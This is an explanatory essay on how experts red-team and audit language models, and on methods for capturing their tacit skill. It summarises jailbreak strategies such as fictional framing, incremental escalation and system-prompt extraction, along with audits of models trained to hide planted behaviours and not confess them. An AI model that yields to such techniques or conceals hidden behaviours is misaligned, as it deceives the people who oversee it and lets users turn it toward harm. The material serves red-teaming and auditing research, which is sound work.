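# How expert red teamers and auditors search for failures in AI models, and whether their methods can be captured

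## What red teamers and auditors do, and why their skill is hard to write down

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its makers can fix the weakness. Red teaming a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of writing inputs, reading the outputs and deciding what to write next. A model audit is an investigation of behaviors or tendencies that the model's developers did not intend or do not know about. Red teamers and auditors use many of the same techniques, and some people do both jobs, but the jobs differ in when the work is finished.

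The term "red team" comes from war games. In the Kriegsspiel that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). American Cold War simulations kept the colours, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems. Few AI researchers outside military and security circles knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but within a year DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have lost part of red teaming's original purpose, which was to question a plan's assumptions, ideally before anyone built anything. The companies mostly use it to look for flaws in finished models.

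### Finding a failure and describing a tendency

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) criticized this definition for not specifying which flaws to look for, who should look, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. Still, the basic goal is clear enough: a red teamer succeeds by getting the system to fail. A single transcript in which a model provides something it should have refused to provide counts as a result, even if the tester never learns why it happened or how often it would happen again.

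If a model overpraises a weak poem, a red teamer looking for flattery can record the reply and move on. An auditor has to find out whether the model flatters everyone, flatters only people who say they wrote the poem, or simply judges poetry badly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) define alignment auditing as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". They built 56 models, planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, in this case an AI system, gets up to ten guesses and succeeds only if one of them describes the planted behaviour, so finding an odd reply is not enough.

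Writers in the field use "red teaming" and "auditing" inconsistently. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) treats red teaming as a form of auditing in which the tester plays an attacker. Older security writing distinguishes the two. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's view that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one makes people share less about possible vulnerabilities. Much of the disagreement is probably over the word "audit", which can mean an inspection that embarrasses the people inspected or an open-ended inquiry into a model.

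### The search problem

Red teamers and auditors both have to search a huge number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different twenty-word prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to test, and each further turn of a conversation multiplies the number. Park and colleagues call the input space "effectively unbounded". Most of what testers try also finds no failure. When 71 people in Park and colleagues' study audited AI shopping assistants without AI help, the mean success rate of their attacks was 4.0%.

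Trying inputs at random is a poor way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs on a fraction *p* of inputs, a tester sampling at random needs 1/*p* tries on average to see it once, or a million tries for a one-in-a-million failure. After *n* random tries without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A thousand clean tries could therefore still miss a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. Even this bound holds only if the test inputs resemble real use, and a red teamer's inputs usually don't. A person with a good hunch about where failures cluster can do far better than chance, and employers hire experts mostly for such hunches.

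Hunches can also keep people searching in the same areas. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowdworkers on a time limit tended to stay in risk areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Subject experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. It is unclear how much of this difference came from skill, because the experts also had more time and looser limits, and organisers had picked them for their knowledge of particular risks.

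Testers' instructions also influence how they work. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single risk area with its own list of subcategories. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions changed. Attacks succeeded more often when the risk was described in very general or very specific terms than when the description was moderately detailed. Examples in the instructions were associated with more successful attacks, and definitions of harm with fewer, so giving testers more written guidance does not reliably help. However, the attackers were language models, and the examples and definitions came bundled in five source templates. The evidence for the effect of any single element is therefore suggestive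 at best, and weaker still for human testers.

Red teamers also have to decide when to stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss bugs. In practice, testers usually stop when their budget runs out. Feffer and colleagues found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks, while other exercises ended after a fixed number of queries or once results stopped changing. Experienced testers can presumably also sense when an area is unlikely to yield more failures, but they rarely describe that sense in their reports.

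The searcher also has to recognise a failure when it appears. Park and colleagues point out that whether a reply is harmful depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 22 practitioners who work on red-teaming datasets. They argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and measures, rather than simply finding it. If they are right, red teamers partly decide what counts as a failure while they search for one.

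### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it. Philosophers and psychologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that guides a person's actions but that the person cannot fully put into words. Polanyi added that police had found a way to draw some of this knowledge out. A witness who could not describe a face could still assemble a likeness from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, although the witness still could not explain how they matched the pictures to the memory.

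A red teamer might be in the witness's position. For example, a tester may read a polite refusal, notice that its wording differs slightly from the last one, and switch to another line of questions. If asked why, the tester may say only that the model seemed close to complying.

Some of what goes unwritten isn't tacit. Some researchers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming in a report without describing the instructions, as Feffer and colleagues found. The public could see specific examples of the bad behaviour in only three of the six cases in the 2024 survey. A willing author could quickly fill these gaps, but tacit knowledge stays missing even when the expert tries to explain it.

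The easiest thing for an expert to hand over is a list of techniques. A technique is one concrete move, such as repeating a question in another language. It often works only on a particular model or for a few months, because developers train against the moves they know about. A strategy is a general approach to finding failures, including when and why to use it. One strategy is to look for conflicts between two of a developer's aims, such as helpfulness and caution, especially when the model behaves well on each aim separately. A strategy can remain useful after the techniques that once carried it out stop working. The judgement of what to try next on a particular model, given its replies so far, is harder to hand over than either.

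*AuditBench* gives a rough idea of how far techniques go without that judgement. Its auditor was an AI agent that questions and tests another model by itself. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it three extra tools for drawing text out of the target, one at a time, its success rate stayed at about 35%. The tools did help when a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs for each one, raising the agent's success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Across their wider set of tools, the researchers found that the agent might barely use a tool, fail to tell signal from noise in the tool's output, or see the evidence but not form the right hypothesis.

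The wrong tool could also make the agent less effective. Some runs let it read test conversations produced by Petri, another auditing agent, which expands seed instructions (short written descriptions of a scenario) into full conversations. The agent caught a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with these transcripts and 17 without them. But it caught a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without. An auditor who could tell which case they were facing would benefit from the transcripts, but using them every time would give slightly worse results on average than chat alone. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might close some of the gap.

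### Who does the work in 2026

The big developers have their own expert red teams, which test models before release. They also hire subject specialists in fields such as national security, health care and law, and pay crowdworkers by the hour. Hobbyists and students join in at public events and through open platforms and bounties, and some of the attackers are now language models. Park and colleagues report that the DEF CON exercise drew over 2,000 people to try to break chatbots made by several big developers. They also cite research in which ordinary users caught failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that appear only in a particular context of use. Expertise at this work is therefore not the same as technical training.

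The newest arrangement puts outside evaluators inside the companies. Most outside experts in the 2024 survey had reached the models only through a programming interface. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cited protection against blind spots as a reason to bring in outsiders. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

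A month later OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let METR set its own priorities within the agreed access and include failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it warned that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

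Critics agree with Transluce on that point, and one of their complaints concerns search. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that such conversations "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Von Arx has a point, because the engineers who built a system often know of weaknesses they have never written down, and an outsider with access only to the model would have to rediscover them.

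### Why try to capture the skill

One reason to write the skill down is that there are too few experts. Park and colleagues note that rigorous red teaming takes people, time and expertise that most organisations adopting generative AI lack. Those organisations also create new failures when they adapt a model to their own field. Written strategies could train newcomers faster than years of trial and error. They would also help with coverage, because a team could see which approaches it has used and which nobody has tried.

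The other pressure is automation. AI attackers work at a scale no human team can match, and they spare people from spending all day inventing and reading disturbing material. But they overlook harms specific to a field and may share the blind spots of the models they test. The workshop proposal *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between scaling up red teaming and keeping human expertise at its centre. Giving AI attackers the experts' knowledge would ease that tension, provided the knowledge isn't lost in the transfer.

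So researchers need to find out what experts do when they search, and whether that knowledge transfers, meaning that a novice or a machine given an expert's strategy then finds measurably more failures. Asking experts what they do will miss part of it, so researchers also watch them work and take them back through past cases. A gain from some other kind of help would not show that expert knowledge transfers. In the shopping-assistant study, AI assistance raised the success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the suggestions came from a language model, so the result doesn't show whether a human expert's strategy would have done as well.

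## Methods for drawing out expert knowledge, and what they miss

Knowledge elicitation means drawing out what an expert knows by interview, observation or analysis of behaviour. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) traces the practice to the nineteenth century, when researchers asked people to perform a task and then describe how they did it. In the early twentieth century, Frederick Taylor and others timed factory workers' movements instead. Most of today's methods date from the 1970s or later, when machines had taken over much physical work and researchers wanted to study judgement, which can't be studied by timing movements.

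Red teamers are easier to study than surgeons or firefighters in one way, because their tools usually log every input and reply. The log leaves out what the tester noticed in a reply and any message the tester considered but didn't send. Researchers can have a language model infer some of the missing reasoning from the log, but the older approach is to ask the tester.

### How much experts leave out

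The best measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck, and then interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers had left out 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. In the interviews, the experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, so careful interviewing still missed about a third of the steps.

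The sample was only three surgeons, so the figures could be too high or too low. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they presumably counted a step as omitted if a surgeon showed it by hand without naming it. The reference list also came from interviews, so anything that none of the surgeons could put into words is missing from it. Still, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern in other fields, where experts often leave out their judgements and decisions.

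A similar figure for red teamers would be hard to produce because nobody has an agreed list of the steps in a good search. But red teamers contribute mostly decisions, which the surgeons left out most often.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud protocol, a person says their thoughts aloud while doing a task. The researcher asks them to keep talking but not to explain themselves, and records what they say and do. Afterwards, the researcher divides the transcript into short statements and sorts them into categories such as observations, guesses and plans.

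Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out the theory behind thinking aloud in *Verbal Reports as Data*. People can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and they just say it. At Level 2, they have to put something nonverbal, such as an image, into words, which may slow them down but shouldn't change their thinking. At Level 3, they are asked to filter their thoughts, explain them or give reasons. This makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, so it can change how they do the task. A red teamer who mutters "shorter than the last refusal" is thinking aloud as intended, but one who says "I'm changing the subject because the model seems wary" may be making up the reason for the researcher.

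Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed people's running commentary contradicted their behaviour. Participants sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. They put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but gave an adequate rule on only 48.4% of trials. Guessing can explain this apparent gap between what they knew and what they could say, because someone who doesn't know the rule will still be right half the time. If *k* is the share of trials on which people knew the answer, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.718, which makes *k* about 0.436, roughly the share on which they gave an adequate rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

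However, much of what a red teamer knows is longer and harder to state than a card-sorting rule. Ericsson and Simon expected think-aloud records to have gaps in such cases. People know that they have recognised something but not how they did it. Practice makes other steps automatic, and people under heavy mental load tend to stop talking. Chess grandmasters, for example, often failed to mention the information that led them straight to a move. A researcher can therefore put some trust in what a red teamer says aloud but shouldn't conclude much from a silence, which may come when the red teamer is using the most skill.

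Talking during a task may also change how people do it. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who only thought aloud did about as well as people who worked in silence, with an average correlation between talking and performance of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People told to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent ones, and both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. A researcher who asks red teamers to justify every move may therefore see a slower but better search than they would normally carry out.

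There may be exceptions to this average, since talking made people perform worse in some experiments on recognising faces and solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. Working conditions can also matter. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) gave people code-breaking tasks and found that the effects of thinking aloud depended on whether they were interrupted, but not on whether they had a time limit.

### Asking afterwards, and the dispute over reasons

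A researcher who doesn't want to disturb the work can ask about it afterward, which psychologists call collecting a retrospective report. Straight after a task, some of the person's thoughts are still in short-term memory. Later, the person has to retrieve them from long-term memory and may fill the gaps with guesses. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" can also lead to guessing, because the person may never have formed the summary needed to answer it. Ericsson and Simon recommend asking about particular occasions soon after they happened. A researcher interviewing a red teamer can also replay the log, stopping at each reply to remind the red teamer of the original words.

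*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against trusting such reports. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. In the experiments they reviewed, people were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, or unaware that they had responded to it. When asked to explain their behaviour, participants were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often give reasons based on common-sense theories about why anyone would act that way, rather than on their memories, and that observers can apply such theories just as well.

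Ericsson and Simon replied that many of the experiments had asked the wrong questions. One asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average, but they had never compared themselves with the average, so they couldn't have known the answer from their own thoughts. Others asked how people would have behaved under different conditions, or asked long after the event. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to work out that they could swing a hanging cord like a pendulum. Those who said the solution came in a single step didn't remember Maier's hint, which seemed to support Nisbett and Wilson, but everyone who described several steps mentioned it. Ericsson and Simon took this to mean that people have little to report after sudden recognition and more after slower reasoning.

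Another critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and objected to its comparison of participants with observers. The objection seems right insofar as matching answers don't show how either group reached them. A participant might remember the real reason while an observer correctly guesses it.

The two sides partly agreed. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they plan, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people invent reasons when they have no memory to draw on. They also conceded that the disputed studies contained little data on what participants had been attending to, so nobody could say how much participants would have reported if they had been asked better questions.

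It is therefore safer to ask a red teamer "What did you notice in that reply?" than "Why did you try that?" Why the attack worked is a separate question, about the AI model rather than the tester's mind. The tester's answer to that question is a hypothesis, which anyone with access to the model can check by changing one feature of the input and trying again.

### Recognition, and interviews about real incidents

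In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions. Experienced commanders rarely reported considering more than one option, according to *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988). They recognised a situation as typical, which gave them a sense of what they could achieve, what to watch for and what to do. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. It differed from the method decision theorists advised, which was to list the options and choose the one with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's worth by its probability and adding the results.

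In the simplest case the commander acts at once, for instance by calling a second alarm after realising that a laundry-chute fire has spread through the top floor. With more time, a commander may first imagine carrying out the action. In the hardest cases commanders consider several actions, one at a time. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass considered three pieces of equipment without comparing them side by side. He saw that the usual harness wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, then thought through using a ladder belt and used it.

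A red teamer may read a reply in much the same way, recognising a kind of weakness and knowing what to try. But the evidence for Klein's account is largely what commanders said, and they could not have reported comparing options if they did it too quickly to notice. Red teamers also usually have more time than fire commanders to weigh alternatives, so the account probably fits their reactions to individual replies better than their plans for a week of testing.

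Klein and his colleagues developed the Critical Decision Method to get at this kind of skill. It is an interview that goes over one past incident several times, and Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in a 1989 paper. The method belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. Klein and MacGregor chose incidents that were unusual but not completely novel, and that went well only because an expert was there. Experts handle routine cases too automatically to say much about them, and in a completely novel case they are novices like everyone else.

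Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe the interview as four passes, which they call sweeps. An invented example shows what each sweep adds. Dana, a red teamer, has been testing an AI assistant that summarises contracts and has found that its summaries sometimes describe pages it could not have read.

In the first pass, the expert chooses an incident in which they made the decisions and tells the story from start to finish while the interviewer mostly listens. Dana says she spent a morning looking for wrong figures and found none. She then uploaded a contract with its appendix missing, and the summary included a claim that the appendix contained nothing unusual. The interviewer now has a finding and the technique of leaving out an appendix.

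In the second pass, the interviewer tells the story back, asks for corrections and works with the expert on a timeline that marks the turning points. With the log open, Dana sees that her original story left out the turning point in her search. Twenty minutes before the missing appendix, she had uploaded a contract with a page too smudged to read, and the assistant had summarised that page as well. She had then tried two other contracts before returning to the idea.

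In the third pass, the interviewer returns to the turning points with prepared questions, such as "What were you looking at?" and "Did you consider any other courses of action?" Dana says that the summary of the smudged page sounded as sure as the rest but contained no names, dates or amounts. She considered asking the assistant whether it had read the page, but thought she would not learn from an apology how often this happened. So she built a case in which reading was impossible. The interviewer now has a cue (confident wording without particulars) and a strategy (remove what the system needs for a check and see whether it still reports having done it).

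The fourth pass consists of "what if" questions. Dana thinks a novice would have dismissed the smudged page as a reading error. If the assistant had pointed out that the appendix was missing, she would have tried a blank page next, and after three or four correct warnings she would have dropped the idea. Her answers show when to persist and when to give up, which a list of techniques usually leaves out.

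The order of events and the wording of the summaries match the log. Dana recalls that the missing details caught her eye, but she may have made the story neater when she retold it. The claim about what a novice would have done is a guess, though the interviewer could test it by showing novices the same summary.

Studies have produced usable results this way. Klein's team interviewed paramedics about how they recognised heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared, and compiled the cues into an inventory that became the basis for a training video. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes using the method with programmers expert at debugging complex systems, whose work is closer to red teaming. Other researchers have interviewed professional attackers, including a group of 15 hackers.

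The method is weaker on how to choose incidents and how to analyze the answers. Klein and MacGregor preferred events from the previous three months, although they found that people still remembered dramatic ones clearly a year or more later. They also warned that vivid and recent events come to mind most easily. Red teamers will presumably pick their successes, so an interviewer who wants to learn how experts abandon a line of attack should also ask about a day when they found nothing. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, complained that the two key publications on the method don't explain the analysis well. This is a serious gap because a single project can produce a lot of material. Power and Alison's study of 31 emergency responders produced more than 51 hours of interviews.

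Brown and colleagues answer worries about faulty memory by saying that the method is meant to show how the expert dealt with the situation, not to recover exactly what happened. Such an account may be enough for a study of management, but not for anyone who wants to pass a strategy on. If Dana is wrong about the cue, a novice or a machine that looks for it will search in the wrong places.

### Mapping the whole job

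A few incidents may not cover everything an expert does. Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, which Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998, is a broader and quicker method. Militello (2026) describes it as a way to make these methods accessible to practitioners who have never studied cognitive psychology.

The expert first draws a task diagram, which splits the job into three to seven steps and shows which ones need the most thought. This usually takes ten to thirty minutes. The interviewer then conducts a knowledge audit, asking for examples of particular aspects of expertise, such as a time when the expert noticed something others had missed or distrusted what the equipment indicated. Finally, the analyst fills in a cognitive demands table, which lists each difficult part of the job, why it is difficult, the errors people commonly make, and the cues and strategies experts use.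 For a red team, one difficult part might be deciding whether an odd reply is a fluke. A common error would be to repeat the input once, get a normal answer and move on.

Guidelines suggest interviewing at least three to five experts, but it isn't obvious who qualifies. Brown and colleagues describe a study of global leadership that required experts to have at least ten years in senior management. A ten-year rule would exclude nearly everyone who red teams chatbots. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are poor guides to expertise, so a red team would do better to choose people by their record of findings, provided the candidates had similar targets and similar amounts of time.

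Hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett and Keith Duncan developed in the 1960s, describes the work more than the person doing it. The analyst divides a goal into subgoals, then divides those again. At each level, a plan specifies the order of the subgoals and the conditions for moving between them. The analyst stops dividing where mistakes are unlikely or would do little harm. In red teaming, the goal of finding failures might divide into choosing a risk area, writing an input, judging the reply and deciding whether to continue. Such a chart is useful for showing that a team has skipped a stage, but it shows little about how an expert decides whether to continue unless the analyst gets that from interviews. The leadership researchers combined the two methods by applying hierarchical task analysis to transcripts of their knowledge audits.

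Grounded theory, a qualitative method introduced by Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss in 1967, builds categories and a theory from the data instead of testing a prior hypothesis. It suits a field in which nobody yet knows the right categories. Researchers label passages in the first few interviews, compare them and group the labels into categories. They then choose further interviewees who might fill gaps or contradict the emerging theory, and stop when new interviews add nothing of substance. Power and Alison used the method to build a model of why emergency commanders fail to decide. A grounded-theory study of red teamers can reveal how they understand their work, including disagreements that a researcher's fixed questions would have missed. By itself, it can't show that the strategies they describe find more failures.

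Some evidence suggests that elicited knowledge is useful in training. Brown and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon of 20 studies of training based on cognitive task analysis. The average gain was 0.87 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trainee ahead of about 81% of the comparison group if scores follow a bell curve. But most of the successes Brown and colleagues mention come from medicine, aviation and the military, where what trainees must learn changes much more slowly than an AI model does.

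### When a hunch deserves trust

An interviewer can accurately record a hunch that is wrong. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, distrusted expert intuition, while Klein admired it. They spent years working through the disagreement, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements for intuition to be trustworthy. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes reliably, and the person needs long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can meet both requirements, but stock pickers mostly can't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the requirements have been met.

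Red teaming only partly meets the first requirement. Cues, like techniques, can go out of date when developers retrain a model. Even a single version can give different replies to the same input, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. But successive models tend to be trained in similar ways, so a tester's sense of where a developer's aims conflict may well outlast a feel for particular phrases.

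Red teamers often get excellent feedback on the failures they find, because many are visible within seconds and a tester can read hundreds of replies in a day. But a tester who abandons a line of questions never learns whether a failure was two messages away. Someone could therefore become very good at spotting a reply that is about to go warong while remaining poor at judging whether an area is safe. Auditors have a harder time, because a tendency may show only across many conversations. Except in exercises with planted behaviours, there may be nobody who can tell them whether they were right.

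Researchers could measure these hunches. Before sending each message, a tester would write down the probability *p* that it will produce a failure. The researcher would then score the forecast as (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the failure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 4% of messages produce failures, a tester who writes 4% every time will average 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. An expert who can tell which messages are more likely to produce failures should be able to beat that score, and a second round on an unfamiliar model would show how much of the advantage remains.

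## Interviews with people who red team language models

The most detailed interviews with red teamers began within weeks of ChatGPT's release. For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski held 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023 with people who were deliberately making language models misbehave. They started with those who posted most about it online and asked each one to suggest others (snowball sampling). The participants included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and some worked for Microsoft or Google. Formal red teams for language models barely existed then, and most participants did this work in their own time.

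The interviews came to 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour each. The researchers hadn't planned to ask for demonstrations, but after the first interview they decided that concrete examples improved the conversation. From then on they asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, as a form of think-aloud. The sessions weren't pure think-aloud, because the interviewers also asked about reasons. The researchers didn't reveal the study's aims until the end, which made it harder for participants to tailor their answers.

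The researchers analysed the transcripts using grounded theory. Two of them labelled three interviews together, then invited one of the interviewees to join the analysis, and the three divided ten more interviews among themselves. They labelled another two together to make their labels consistent, and left the last 13 to Inie. They applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the labels into 16 categories with some left over, and condensed these into one account of red teamers' motives, circumstances and strategies. One person labelled nearly half the interviews alone and one of the labellers was also an interviewee, so another team might well have drawn the categories differently.

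Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting how many people said something. In their paper, "many" means 7 to 13 participants and "some" means 4 to 6. They wanted to map the ways people work, including unusual ways, so their study can show that a way of searching exists but not how common it is.

### What participants thought they were doing

Participants had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred words like alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers settled on red teaming because of five characteristics. Participants looked for a model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand, and acted as a loose team, borrowing and adapting one another's finds. They also had what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, mixing things together to see what happened, often without knowing why it worked.

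Some of these findings follow from whom the researchers chose to interview. They were interested in people who wrote their own prompts and shared the results openly, so participants would be expected to work by hand and describe their motives as harmless. Working by hand is also outdated as part of a definition of red teaming, since large red teams now use software for much of the job.

The alchemist mindset matters most for anyone hoping to capture the skill. One participant compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. Another rejected the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool will do, and said red teaming was more like a pile of unlabelled powders and potions. Inie said in an interview for *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025) that the more senior interviewees were, the more likely they were to talk about magic. She thought they were describing gaps in their understanding.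 That would fit the pattern in other fields, where experts struggle to explain their own skill. Senior people may also have been more aware of how little anyone understood these models.

### Twelve strategies and thirty-five techniques

To classify the attacks, Inie and colleagues went through 190 passages labelled "strategy" and 134 labelled "tool". They ended up with 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five categories.

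| Category | What the tester changes | Strategies | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The form of the message, such as its style or format | 3 | 15 |
| Rhetoric | How the tester argues for a request or leads up to it | 2 | 5 |
| Possible worlds | The rules of an imagined setting | 2 | 3 |
| Fictionalizing | The genre, story or role | 3 | 7 |
| Stratagems | The conditions of the attempt, such as sampling another reply | 2 | 5 |

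One technique appears under two strategies, so there are 34 distinct techniques. The counts are a poor guide to which categories are most useful. Language has 15 techniques partly because the researchers listed text formats separately, while they counted "scenarios" as one technique however many scenarios people invent.

The researchers found that participants were rarely systematic about when and why to use an approach, so the researchers' taxonomy sorts attacks mostly by what the tester does to the message. A novice could learn from it what kinds of attack to try, but not which to try first on a particular model or when to give up. Participants' descriptions of how they worked are more useful for those decisions.

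### How participants searched

One participant said the work depended largely on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". This sounds a lot like how the fire commanders recognised a situation and knew what to do. The researchers don't list the cues behind these judgements, which a Critical Decision Method interviewer would have asked about. The same participant also had a slower method. They wrote as if for a diligent person with a high-school education who couldn't ask questions, then looked for problems in the output and worked backwards from each one to the wording that might have caused it.

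Another participant escalated by small steps. They wanted a model to describe turning the whole world into paper clips, a scenario from a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal. They began by asking for ordinary business advice about paper clips and then asked for larger and larger quantities. This makes the model more likely to agree. It also gives the tester more information than a refusal of the final request alone, because if the model agrees to four steps and refuses the fifth, the tester knows roughly where the limit is.

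Long conversations can also hinder testers, because a model's replies depend on what came earlier. One participant dealt with this by starting a clean session. Another complained that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only fix was to undo the conversation until they were gone. A clean session also lets a tester check whether a failure depends on the earlier messages. But restarting loses any progress made through escalation, so the tester has to judge whether the conversation so far is helping. Inie and colleagues don't report how participants made that judgment, although it is probably a large part of the skill.

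It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has worked. If a tester gets a chatbot to produce what look like its hidden instructions, the model may have made them up. One participant solved this by writing their own hidden instructions, including an answer the model was supposed to keep secret, so that any leak was easy to recognise. But this method tests the tester's own setup, and the finished product may have other protections.

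Participants also disagreed about what repeated tries show. One described people who find a prompt that produces toxic text, run it 100 times, get 12 toxic replies and say that the model is 12% toxic. The figure applies only to that prompt, which they picked because it worked. Even for that prompt, 12 failures in 100 tries are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 20%.

Most participants who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. People generally stopped when the output was good enough for their purposes, and many were just curious or having fun. This is a reasonable way to find a failure, but it doesn't show how many others remain.

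### A grid of approaches and attributes

The most systematic method in the interviews was a grid for finding bias. One participant would list 10 to 20 ways of attacking a model along one side of a spreadsheet and personal attributes along the other. The attributes were race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, age, ability and body type. The participant would then try each attack with each attribute to see whether the model failed more often on, say, gender than on race.

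With 15 approaches and seven attributes, the grid has 105 cells. One try per cell would reveal little, because the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Twenty tries per cell would produce 2,100 replies, which would take a tester 17.5 hours to judge at 30 seconds each.

The grid makes good use of those hours because every reply counts towards both an approach and an attribute. Suppose that with one approach, the model fails twice in 20 tries on gender and once in 20 on age. That difference means almost nothing. But each attribute gets 300 tries across all 15 approaches. If the model fails 30 times on gender (10%) and 15 times on age (5%), the gap is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. However, seven attributes make 21 possible pairs, and one or two of those may show a gap this large by luck.

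The averages can also hide a failure. If the model fails in half the tries that use one approach on disability, and nowhere else in the grid, it has 10 failures in 2,100 tries, or less than 0.5% overall. The failure rate is still only 3.3% for disability and 7.1% for that approach. A tester has to look at the individual cell to see the 50% failure rate.

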